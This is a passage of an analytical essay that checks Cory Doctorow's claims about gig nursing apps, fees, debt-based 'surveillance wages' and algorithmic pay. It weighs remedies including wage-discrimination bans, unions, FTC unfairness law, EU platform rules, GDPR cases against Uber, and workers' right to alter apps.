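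The apps do keep individual scores. ShiftMed's reliability score depends on how many shifts a worker completes, how early she cancels and whether she stays late, which can count against her. Workers with high scores get earlier access to new shifts, and those with low scores can be suspended. Wells and Spilda report that workers suspect a low score also reduces the pay they see, but do not establish that it does.

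Such scores can affect patients too. Kristin, a nursing assistant near Portland, Oregon, tested positive for Covid-19 and could not work out how to cancel her shift on Clipboard Health without losing attendance points. She asked the facility to cancel for her, but it refused, and she went to work sick.

The facilities face much smaller penalties. A hospital that cancels a CareRev shift more than two hours ahead pays the nurse nothing, and one that cancels later sometimes pays for two to four hours. Dana, a nurse in St. Louis, arranges childcare for her son and then wakes at five to find out whether she still has work. A hospital can also send a nurse home partway through a shift and pay only for the hours worked.

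Workers must leave location tracking on while they travel to a facility, and they use their phones to clock in. Some lost pay because a weak signal kept them from starting the shift in the app. Doctorow writes that a nurse's reliability score falls if she loses her connection in traffic, but the brief reports lost wages from connection problems, not lower scores.

### Higher rates and higher costs

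On average, these workers reported higher hourly rates than employees in the same jobs earn. The nursing assistants reported an average of $22, compared with $18.33 for employed assistants, and the registered nurses reported $59, compared with $45.42. The AI Now Institute's follow-up report cautions that the higher rates did not necessarily reach most workers. Nineteen of the 29 planned to continue because they liked the work overall, and two of those said they would leave health care if they couldn't. Many needed flexible hours to look after children, spouses or elderly relatives.

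Doctorow leaves out these findings but draws on the worse ones from the same interviews. Fourteen of the 29 interviewees said they could not live on app work alone, four earned so little that they qualified for Medicare or Medicaid, and 13 said they had taken excessive risks with their own health or safety. Kristin developed a hernia while moving a patient, and Clipboard Health paid her nothing for the shift, saying she had walked out.

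Twenty-nine interviews can't establish what gig nurses earn across the country, but the higher rates are easy to believe because they attracted many of these workers to gig work. Wells and Spilda also cite research by Chia Yu Lien, who found that nursing homes pay a premium for gig staff and take in more residents to cover it, which adds to regular employees' work.

The difference in hourly rates overstates how much better off a gig worker is. CareRev, Clipboard Health and ShiftKey treat workers as independent contractors, so they owe both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll taxes, about 14 percent of what they earn after business expenses. An assistant who earns $22 an hour and pays $1 an hour in app fees would have about $18 left after that tax. An employee who earns $18.33 would have about $17 after paying only her own share. The gig worker is therefore roughly $1 an hour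 ahead, before counting uniforms or unpaid sick days. By the same calculation, a registered nurse doing gig work is nearly $8 an hour ahead, which could pay for a good deal of insurance and time off.

### From $23 to $13 an hour

Doctorow's main example of low pay is a worker whose rate of $23 an hour "cashes out to $13/hour." He calls her a nurse, but Ashley (her name in the brief) is a nursing assistant in rural Pennsylvania. In Pluralistic's *Nurses whose shitty boss is a shitty app* (December 2024), he attributes the drop to ShiftKey's "junk fees." He lists daily charges of $3.67 for safety checks, $2.14 for accident insurance and $0.21 for malpractice insurance, plus a finder's fee of $6 a shift and a $2 fee for same-day pay.

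The finder's fee does not exist. The first three charges add up to $6.02, and the $6 in the brief is their total, which Doctorow counted again as a separate fee. With the optional $2, Ashley pays $8.02 a shift, or about $1 an hour over eight hours. Even with the double-counted $6, the charges come to only $1.75 an hour, or $14 a shift. A fall in pay from $23 to $13 an hour would take $80 out of the same shift.

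The brief makes this mistake easy because it gives the $13 immediately after the fees, as what remains "when all of these costs are taken into consideration," and shows no calculation. Wells and Spilda give a better clue in a later essay in *Nursing on Demand*, where they write that Ashley's $23 shrinks "after taxes and expenses" to less than she used to earn as a substitute teacher.

Taxes and expenses could plausibly account for the difference. After $1 in fees, payroll taxes would take about $3 an hour and leave Ashley with about $19. Income tax, travel, uniforms and licenses would have to take another $6. Driving could be a large part of that for someone in a rural area. At 67 cents a mile, the US tax agency's standard rate for 2024, a 40-mile round trip costs about $3.35 an hour over an eight-hour shift. This is only a reconstruction, because Wells and Spilda don't publish Ashley's expenses.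 If their $13 is what she has left after income tax, it also isn't directly comparable with an employee's $18.33, which is before tax.

Doctorow's objection to the safety fee is still sound. ShiftKey used to charge about $72 a year for background checks and drug screening. The fee is $3.67 a shift, so a worker passes that amount on her twentieth shift. Someone who works 200 shifts a year pays $734, though the company doesn't screen her for every shift.

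The fees have risen since then. The table uses the figures from the two reports and assumes an eight-hour shift and, for 2026, payment through the ShiftKey Wallet.

| ShiftKey charge per shift | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fee | $3.67 | $3.89 |
| Accident insurance | $2.14 | $2.14 |
| Malpractice insurance | $0.21 | $1.94 |
| Required total | $6.02 | $7.97 |
| Optional fast payment | $2.00 | $2.95 |
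| Total with fast payment | $8.02 | $10.92 |
| Cost per hour | $1.00 | $1.37 |

Nearly all the increase in required fees comes from malpractice insurance, which now costs nine times as much as before. Workers who take fast payment on a debit card pay $2.99 or 2 percent of their earnings, whichever is greater. For an assistant on $23.25 an hour, the AI Now Institute puts the total at $11.69 a shift, or about 6 percent of her gross pay. That is a substantial charge on low wages, though it amounts to less than $1.50 an hour.

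### The evidence on debt

The claim about debt comes from one sentence in the 2024 brief. Wells and Spilda write that apps "may" base pay on what they know about the wages a nurse has accepted before, how often she bids, or "how much credit card or other kinds of debt they might hold." They give no source for the claim about debt. None of the workers they quote on pay reports an offer that changed with her finances, and the brief identifies no data broker, contract or purchase.

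Doctorow dropped the "may" within days, writing in his December 2024 post that apps use financial data from brokers to predict how desperate each nurse is, so that the more she owes on her credit cards, "the lower the wage the app will offer." He presented this as something the brief had revealed.

Doctorow made the claim more specific in February 2025, when he gave the Ursula Franklin Lecture at the University of Toronto. According to the text in Pluralistic's *With Great Power Came No Responsibility*, he said that before ShiftKey offers a nurse a shift, it buys her credit history to learn how much card debt she has and whether it is overdue. The brief's sentence is about gig nursing apps in general and doesn't mention ShiftKey or overdue payments.

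He repeated the claim that year at a legal technology conference in Chicago, the ABA Journal (2025) reported. In September 2026, Doctorow wrote in *Lindsay Owens's "Gouged"* (2026) that Wells had co-authored a report describing how nursing apps "collude with data-brokers" to find out what nurses owe. His link for this goes to his own post of December 2024.

Other writers now attribute the stronger version of the claim to the brief itself. *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare*, an article on Nurse.org, quotes the brief as finding that some platforms "use data-brokers to determine nurse debt levels." Those words do not appear in the brief's discussion of pay.

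Wells and Spilda have remained more cautious. In *Nursing on Demand* they again write that a company "may" use what it knows about a worker's debt. In their 2026 report with Pinto, they write that opaque pay structures "can create" surveillance wages, a looser name for pay set with personal data. They quote Nina DiSalvo of Towards Justice, a labor advocacy group, on companies that use payday loans to infer how little someone might accept, but she was talking about employers generally. In *On Call for America*, her testimony to a congressional subcommittee that June, Wells (2026) said that nursing apps' pay systems "could also enable" surveillance wages, and did not mention debt. If she had proof that apps were buying nurses' credit histories, she would have had good reason to present it there.

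Clipboard Health and ShiftKey did not immediately reply when Fortune (2026) asked about the April report, and none of the app companies that Bansal contacted responded. The lack of replies isn't evidence that the companies buy credit data.

Doctorow's claim could be true. Brokers sell financial data, and an app could use it to recommend a lower bid to a worker in debt. But asking a nurse to bid is a simpler way for ShiftKey to learn how little she will work for. A nurse who badly needs money will probably bid low, and ShiftKey can record her bid at no cost. Credit data would be most useful for workers who have not yet bid.

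The claim would also be fairly easy to test. Researchers could recruit assistants with similar licenses, scores and work histories but very different debts, and compare the bids that ShiftKey recommends to them for the same shift. Nurses could also check their own credit files, since credit bureaus must disclose who has requested them. However, those files might not show data bought from a less regulated broker.

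Doctorow also treats the apps as more alike than they are. In Toronto he described ShiftKey, ShiftMed and CareRev as a "cartel." Wells and Spilda call ShiftMed "a welcome outlier" because it hires its workers as employees, and note that it has no business relationship with ShiftKey. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) reported that, of the 11 US platforms it rated, only ShiftMed could ensure that workers earned the minimum wage after costs. ShiftMed's employees can still face harsh conditions. When a supervisor told one assistant who had just worked 16 hours to stay for four more, she called ShiftMed, which told her that the facility could require it.

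### Pay software for ordinary employers

In *Your boss wants to use surveillance data to cut your wages* (Pluralistic, April 2026), Doctorow uses the nurses to introduce a wider claim. He writes that employers now buy software that sets base wages, raises and bonuses according to each person's "perceived desperation," inferred from commercial surveillance data. His main evidence is a study by Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón, which he describes as a survey of 500 large firms.

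The 500 firms that Dubal and Negrón examined for *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, published by Equitable Growth in August 2025, were vendors of AI products for managing workers, not employers. Dubal and Negrón identified 20 vendors whose products they considered highly likely to produce surveillance pay. Five of the 20 served customer service, four health care, one delivery and one manufacturing, and the other nine sold to several industries. Sixteen linked their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most did not let workers see the data or logic behind their pay.

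Dubal and Negrón could observe what the products were designed to do and name some of the companies that use them, including Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive, but they did not observe anyone's wages. So they write that some products "very likely" result in automated wage calculations, and in other cases describe how they "suspect" customers use them. Their categories are also hard to apply. They list Level AI and Uniphore, which analyze customer calls, among the vendors whose products probably lead to automated wage calculations, then write that the two companies' products are not integrated into pay systems based on performance metrics.

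The study is good evidence that employers can buy tools for linking close monitoring to pay. It doesn't show how many do so, or that Colgate-Palmolive pays anyone less because of the software. Most of the data the study describes are about work, such as productivity, customer satisfaction and behavior on the job. A call-center worker who loses a bonus over a badly measured score has a real grievance, but this can happen without her employer knowing her credit-card balance.

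There is less evidence that employers use debt to set pay. Doctorow takes the claim from a MarketWatch article, in which DiSalvo says that some systems use a payday loan or a high credit card balance to infer the lowest pay a candidate might accept. The summary in Slashdot's *Are Employers Using Your Data To Figure Out the Lowest Salary* doesn't name any of these systems. Doctorow acknowledges that companies "universally deny" using surveillance data to set wages, though he doesn't believe them.

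He gives two reasons such systems would be dangerous if employers did use them. Several employers in a town could buy the same software and make a job-seeker the same low offer without agreeing to fix wages. And because women and Black and brown workers are more likely to be in debt, a formula based on debt could lower their pay without using sex or race. The second argument would apply especially to nursing assistants, about 89 percent of whom are women and more than half of whom are Black or people of color.

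Doctorow's account of why this would be profitable is weaker. He argues that the software doesn't have to be accurate, since an offer slightly above the least a worker would take still saves money. That is true when the offer is too high, but one that is too low may leave a shift unfilled, which is a serious problem for a hospital with a legally required ratio of staff to patients.

Negrón has since described a more ordinary way for software to lower pay. In the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), she writes that most workplaces don't set pay with a single algorithmic wage tool. Instead, a timekeeping system records that someone clocked in late or missed a break, the payroll system applies a rule, and the worker loses paid minutes, a bonus or her eligibility for benefits. Data brokers' scores can sometimes be part of this process, but she treats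 them as an added risk rather than the usual case. She told Fortune in August 2026 that many employers use monitoring tools openly and consult employee boards about them, while others score workers in ways the workers can't see.

Workers can't tell from a paycheck which kind of employer they have. Negrón wants investigators to be able to see records of which data a system used, which rule it applied, what changed as a result and who approved it. With those records from ShiftKey, investigators could tell whether a nurse's debts had ever affected her pay.

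## The remedies: labor law, privacy law and the right to alter apps

In September 2026 Doctorow reviewed *Gouged*, a book on surveillance pricing by Lindsay Owens, who runs the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative. He praised most of it, but the last chapter disappointed him. It advises readers to talk to their friends, protect their privacy and favor companies that avoid such practices. Doctorow would have preferred "a half-dozen well-thought-through, well-explained rules or laws."

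Doctorow's proposals are scattered over several years of posts, and he borrows most of them. He endorses Dubal's ban on algorithmic wage discrimination, puts his main hope in unions and wants a new federal privacy law. He adds a right for workers to alter the apps that manage them.

### Dubal's ban

Dubal proposes banning companies from using anything they know about a worker to calculate that worker's pay. Workers could not sign away this protection, so a platform could not escape the ban with a consent clause in its terms of service. Dubal expects that companies would then collect less data, because they would have less use for it.

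Dubal leaves much of the detail open. Her most concrete version, in a footnote, would let ride-hailing and food-delivery companies set pay using only distance, driving time, location and time of day, on top of a uniform wage floor for every hour worked. She does not settle whether a ban should apply only to firms that dominate their market, or whether it should allow digital bonuses that every worker can earn on the same terms. Doctorow's summary of the proposal in his April 2023 essay, "Just make it illegal," does not address these questions.

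One objection is that workers would lose legitimate bonuses. Whether they would depends on how the law is drafted. If it allowed uniform bonuses, Uber could still pay $100 for a hundred rides, provided it made every driver the same offer. It could also still pay a published Friday-night rate for the airport. Surge pay that follows demand minute by minute might not be allowed, since Dubal's list doesn't include demand. Some drivers would certainly lose money, including any who now get better offers than other drivers.

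Uber has little basis for objecting to the narrow version. Uber spokesperson Zahid Arab said in a 2023 statement, which Pluralistic reproduces, that the company does not consider a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history when it calculates fares. If that is still true, a ban on using this data would not change Uber's fares.

A harder problem is that a ban on personalized pay could leave all drivers with the lower rate. Take the earlier example of a passenger who pays $25, with some drivers willing to accept $10 and others holding out for $15. Suppose Uber knows which drivers are which and pays each the minimum they would accept, until a ban forces it to make everyone the same offer. A $15 offer leaves Uber $10 a trip, while a $10 offer leaves it $15, but only when the driver accepts. If half the drivers would accept $10, the lower offer brings in $7.50 on average, so Uber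 would offer $15 and the drivers who had been getting $10 would gain $5 a trip. But if 80 percent would accept $10, the lower offer brings in $12 on average, so Uber would offer everyone $10. The drivers who most needed money would gain nothing, and those holding out for $15 would lose the work. Real markets are more complicated, but the example shows why the wage floor in Dubal's footnote matters as much as the ban.

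A 2025 Colorado bill, HB25-1264, would have barred companies from using surveillance data and automated systems to set individual prices or wages, but it did not pass. Members of Congress introduced a federal bill with a similar aim that July.

### Pay for waiting, and what it does to flexible hours

A wage floor might restrict when people can work, because a company that has to pay for waiting time loses money on every idle driver and has a reason to limit how many log on. A ban on personal data in pay formulas would not have this effect.

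This has happened in New York City, where the minimum-pay formula takes account of the time drivers spend without a passenger. In his speech *Life in Hawtch-Hawtch*, Alvaro Bedoya (2024), then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described the consequences for one driver, Mohamed Mohamed. Mohamed had completed 21,000 rides over nine years and accepted every job. In 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking him out of their apps without warning. On the day Bloomberg's reporters followed him, he could not get fares for three of his five hours on the road. Bedoya said Mohamed was now working 12-hour shifts to earn what he used to earn in less time.

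Bedoya uses the story to show that software has taken away drivers' control over their work. The Bloomberg investigation he cites traced the lockouts to the city's pay formula, which rewarded the companies for keeping drivers offline. So a rule meant to pay drivers for waiting left some of them less free to choose their hours. That is a real loss, but it doesn't justify leaving waiting unpaid, since Mohamed was still sitting in his car and now earned nothing for it. A rule could also require companies to tell drivers in advance when they will be able to work.

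Employee status is the usual legal route to such a floor, but it has proved slow. James Farrar, Yaseen Aslam and 25 other British drivers sued Uber in 2015. Six years later, the UK Supreme Court held that they were entitled to the minimum wage for all the time they were logged on. According to Dubal, Uber continued to guarantee the minimum wage only for engaged time, arguing that its business had changed since the case began.

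On January 27, 2026, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to rule that all Uber drivers are employees, although a lower court had sided with the union FNV. Eurofound (2026) reports that some drivers supported Uber in the case and described themselves as entrepreneurs. In California, app drivers are still contractors under Proposition 22. Whether gig workers are misclassified therefore depends on the country and sometimes on the driver, though Doctorow writes as though misclassification were an established fact about gig work.

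### The European directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is meant to make these cases easier to win. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the company has to prove otherwise. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, have a human decide on suspensions and dismissals, and consult workers' representatives before changing the systems. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The European Commission estimates that platforms misclassify one in five of their workers.

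The directive targets both the secrecy around the pay formula and the contractor status that lets a platform avoid a minimum wage, but it does not ban individually calculated pay. Workers would gain a right to contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Human review makes sense for a suspension but is less practical for pay, because an app may send a driver dozens of offers in a day and the driver has only seconds to answer each one.

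Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed the December 2, 2026, deadline to write the directive into national law. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three among the topics of a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Unions fear that some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

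### Unions

Doctorow considers unions more important than any statute. In his December 2024 post on nursing apps, he argues that the only way workers have resisted taking on their bosses' risks is by forming unions and then using them to win strong labor laws. On Pluralistic he calls those laws "an important backstop" but no substitute for a union.

Unions can bargain over software as well as wages. Bedoya notes that the Communications Workers of America has negotiated terms that stop call centers from using emotion-analysis software to discipline its members. Dubal says that some union contracts already give companies a flexible workforce in return for predictable wages. Bargaining also suits practices that change quickly, because a union can reopen a contract sooner than a legislature can amend a law.

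In the United States, federal law protects collective bargaining only for employees, and contractors who agree on a minimum price may be accused of price fixing. In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a law that lets app drivers unionize under state supervision whether or not they are employees. A drivers' union won certification there in 2026, which gives it the right to negotiate a contract. The union has not yet shown whether it can make Uber and Lyft disclose their formulas or offer all drivers the same bonuses.

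Some state bills would loosen the rules in health care by exempting gig nursing platforms from regulations on nurse staffing agencies. A company such as ShiftKey could then fill the same shifts with fewer obligations. An exemption would remove one regulator with reason to investigate whether platforms base pay on a nurse's debts, though it wouldn't authorize that practice, which nobody has yet documented.

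### Does existing law already forbid it?

Doctorow has claimed more than once that it does. He relies partly on Bedoya, who argued in his November 2024 speech that some workplace surveillance may be an unfair trade practice. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

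Bedoya illustrates each condition with a different industry. For injury, he describes "Jake," a Florida warehouse worker who twisted and lunged every ten seconds for ten hours a day and eventually damaged two spinal discs. The locked-out New York drivers are his example of harm that workers cannot avoid, since both major apps treated them the same way. For the weighing of benefits against harm, he uses call centers, where software that is supposed to detect emotion has mistaken a customer's laughter for distress and worked poorly with Southern and Filipino accents.

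This approach has an advantage over labor law because it doesn't depend on whether a worker is an employee. In 2021 the FTC recovered $61.7 million in withheld tips for Amazon Flex delivery drivers, who are contractors, though that case was about deception. All 50 states have similar laws against unfair practices, so their attorneys general could bring cases too.

In Pluralistic's *Bossware is unfair (in the legal sense, too)* (2024), Doctorow reports that algorithmic management meets all three conditions "and is thus illegal." Bedoya said only that such practices "may" be unfair. He was speaking for himself, had not investigated the companies and warned that cases would take time. Doctorow also says there is no benefit to offset the harm, while Bedoya expected employers to claim one and cited a report that customer satisfaction rose 13 percent at ten large call centers with emotion-analysis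 software. Doctorow also applies to Jake's case an official finding of a "direct connection" between monitoring and injuries, but that finding was about two other warehouses.

An agency would need to bring a separate case against personalized pay and show that a company's formula lowered particular workers' pay. Outsiders have struggled to prove this about Uber.

Employers' lawyers object that the FTC should not do the work of labor agencies. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) called the idea an "extraordinary usurpation" of labor enforcement. It was responding to an earlier Bedoya speech, which argued that misclassification is an unfair method of competition because it lets cheats undercut honest employers. The published version, *Overawed*, answers the objection well by noting that Congress used the phrase "unfair method of competition" to describe substandard pay in the Fair Labor Standards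 Act, the main federal wage law.

The argument lost its advocate at the FTC when President Trump dismissed Bedoya in March 2025. In the post on nursing apps, Doctorow had predicted that the agency under Trump would act against such a company only if the company annoyed the president.

### The Robinson-Patman Act

Doctorow also writes that Dubal "proposes that algorithmic wage discrimination violates" the Robinson-Patman Act, a federal antitrust law of 1936, but her claim is weaker. The act stops a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same commodity, such as by selling flour to a supermarket chain for less than to the grocer next door. Dubal writes that variable pay violates the "spirit" of the act, and only if one accepts the platforms' view that drivers are consumers of their technology. She adds that the Supreme Court's reading of the act suggests it may not cover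 services.

Nobody can use the present Robinson-Patman Act to challenge a paycheck, because it covers only sales of goods. Uber buys a driver's labor or, by its own description, sells the driver a matching service. The act also amended the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity." Unions fought for that sentence to protect themselves from antitrust suits, and they would have little to gain from weakening it. Congress could extend the Robinson-Patman Act to services, as one legal scholar has proposed in response to Uber's surge prices.

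State antitrust law is a more direct remedy. In June 2022 members of Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber and Lyft in California, asking the court to stop the companies from setting pay with "hidden algorithms" instead of open rates for each mile, minute or trip. Dubal notes that even a victory would bind only those two companies.

### Cutting off the data

Privacy law would act earlier, before a company has data to put into a pay formula. Doctorow argues that workers should have the right to know what data a company collects about them, who receives it and how they use it. He thinks a federal law is politically possible because it has such an odd coalition behind it, including both Black Lives Matter protesters and January 6 rioters, since police obtained location data on both groups.

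Doctorow exaggerates how little Congress has done. He dates the last major update to US privacy law to 1988, when Congress stopped video stores from disclosing customers' rentals, but Congress also passed laws on health records in 1996 and on children's online data in 1998. He is right that privacy law has a gap, because neither of these later laws covers a driver's trip history or a nurse's bids.

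Such a law would work best against data brokers. If ShiftKey could not buy credit records, no one would need to prove how its formula used them. The law would do much less about the information a platform gathers in the course of business. Uber needs to know that a driver refused a trip so it can offer the trip to someone else, and ShiftKey cannot run an auction without recording the bids. To stop a company from reusing those records to set pay, the law would have to restrict what it does with data it lawfully holds, which is close to Dubal's ban.

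AB 2564, a California bill on surveillance pricing, missed its final vote in 2026. It dealt with consumer prices, so it would not have covered wages. California's general privacy law has applied to workers since January 2023, and drivers there hope to use it to request their data.

### What drivers have done with access rights

European drivers have had such rights for longer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Farrar saw why these rights mattered when Uber came to his employment tribunal with stacks of paper showing every hour he had worked and every job he had refused. He then founded Worker Info Exchange, which later helped with the British study of trip records.

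Raw trip data doesn't show how Uber uses it. Farrar says that drivers really want "inference data," meaning what the company has concluded about them and how those conclusions affect their earnings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data and profiling in its pay system. The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to justify withholding relevant information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). That October, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision for drivers its software had dismissed. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance.

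In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending and removing drivers automatically, without proper notice or human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that the fine rests partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

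Worker Info Exchange wants the courts to apply the same article to pay. Its new collective action, on behalf of about 241,000 drivers, seeks damages and an order to stop the practice (Irish Examiner, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*). The group filed it at the Amsterdam District Court for drivers in seven countries (TaxiPoint, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*). British drivers put their lost income at £5,300 a year. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK*, 2026). The drivers will have to persuade the court that a single fare, or the pattern of fares over time, affects them as seriously as losing an account does.

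Dubal doubted in 2023 that transparency would give workers much power. By the time a court orders a company to explain its formula, the company has probably changed it, and a driver who understands the formula still has no way to negotiate over it. She also doubts that data cooperatives, in which workers pool their records, can fix this. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, helps members work out their true hourly earnings and sells pooled data to cities and transport agencies. It relied on Argyle, a data broker, to import records from the gig apps automatically. Argyle also supplied data to an insurance business that could use it to turn gig workers down, so a project meant to give workers control of their data could help other companies profile them.

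Worker Info Exchange replies that it never meant data to replace bargaining and wants workers' data trusts to strengthen unions, as the lawyer Anton Ekker explains in an interview for Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project*. Dubal partly agrees, since data from Driver's Seat made possible the wage study by Rideshare Drivers United and has helped cities write pay rules. The Dutch fine also suggests that she was somewhat too pessimistic about the GDPR, at least on dismissals, though no court has yet proved her wrong on pay.

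### Para, tuyul apps and the right to tinker

Doctorow's own contribution is countertwiddling. He wants to change the laws that stop workers from reverse-engineering, deceiving or taking control of the apps they work for. This would weaken the advantage a platform has when it makes an offer, because it knows far more than the worker does.

Doctorow's American example is Para, an app for DoorDash couriers. DoorDash hid part of the pay for a delivery until the courier had accepted it. Para revealed the full amount beforehand, so couriers could refuse bad jobs without having to guess the tip. DoorDash attacked Para and said it was breaking the law. Doctorow says to "take your pick" of which law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass digital locks on software, even for some purposes that don't infringe copyright. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes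 unauthorized access to computers, and a platform's terms of service can prohibit outside tools. A small developer may well give up before a court decides which of these applies.

Seeing the pay in advance may help less than Doctorow expects. Uber's upfront offers also show drivers the pay before they accept a job, but in Kala's comparison, base pay fell after Uber introduced them. It fell least for the choosiest drivers, so the information seems most useful to people who can afford to turn down work. Doctorow also imagines cooperatives whose software would refuse every job below an agreed rate. That would help poorer drivers more, but it is also the kind of agreement among contractors that can lead to an antitrust suit.

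In Indonesia, drivers and programmers have built a set of "tuyul" apps that override the official ones. Doctorow describes one used at railway stations. The ride-hailing company gives pickups only to drivers right outside the station, so drivers circle in dangerous traffic when a train comes in. The tuyul app lets a driver park nearby and send the company a false GPS position at the station entrance.

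In this case the deception makes the street safer and delays the passenger by perhaps a minute. But a driver three kilometers away can use the same false position to get ahead of a driver who is really waiting at the station. The passenger then waits longer, and the other driver loses out, not the company. A right to alter apps would need to distinguish between showing workers information that a platform hides and sending the platform false information. Doctorow defends both and does not discuss where the limit should be.

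Doctorow calls such tools "a prelude to unionization and employer regulation, not a substitute for it." But workers may need a union contract or a law on dismissals to protect them before they can use these tools safely. Repealing Section 1201 would protect the makers of an app like Para, though DoorDash could still remove the couriers who use it. Doctorow writes that Uber throws drivers off its app for checking what the passenger is paying.
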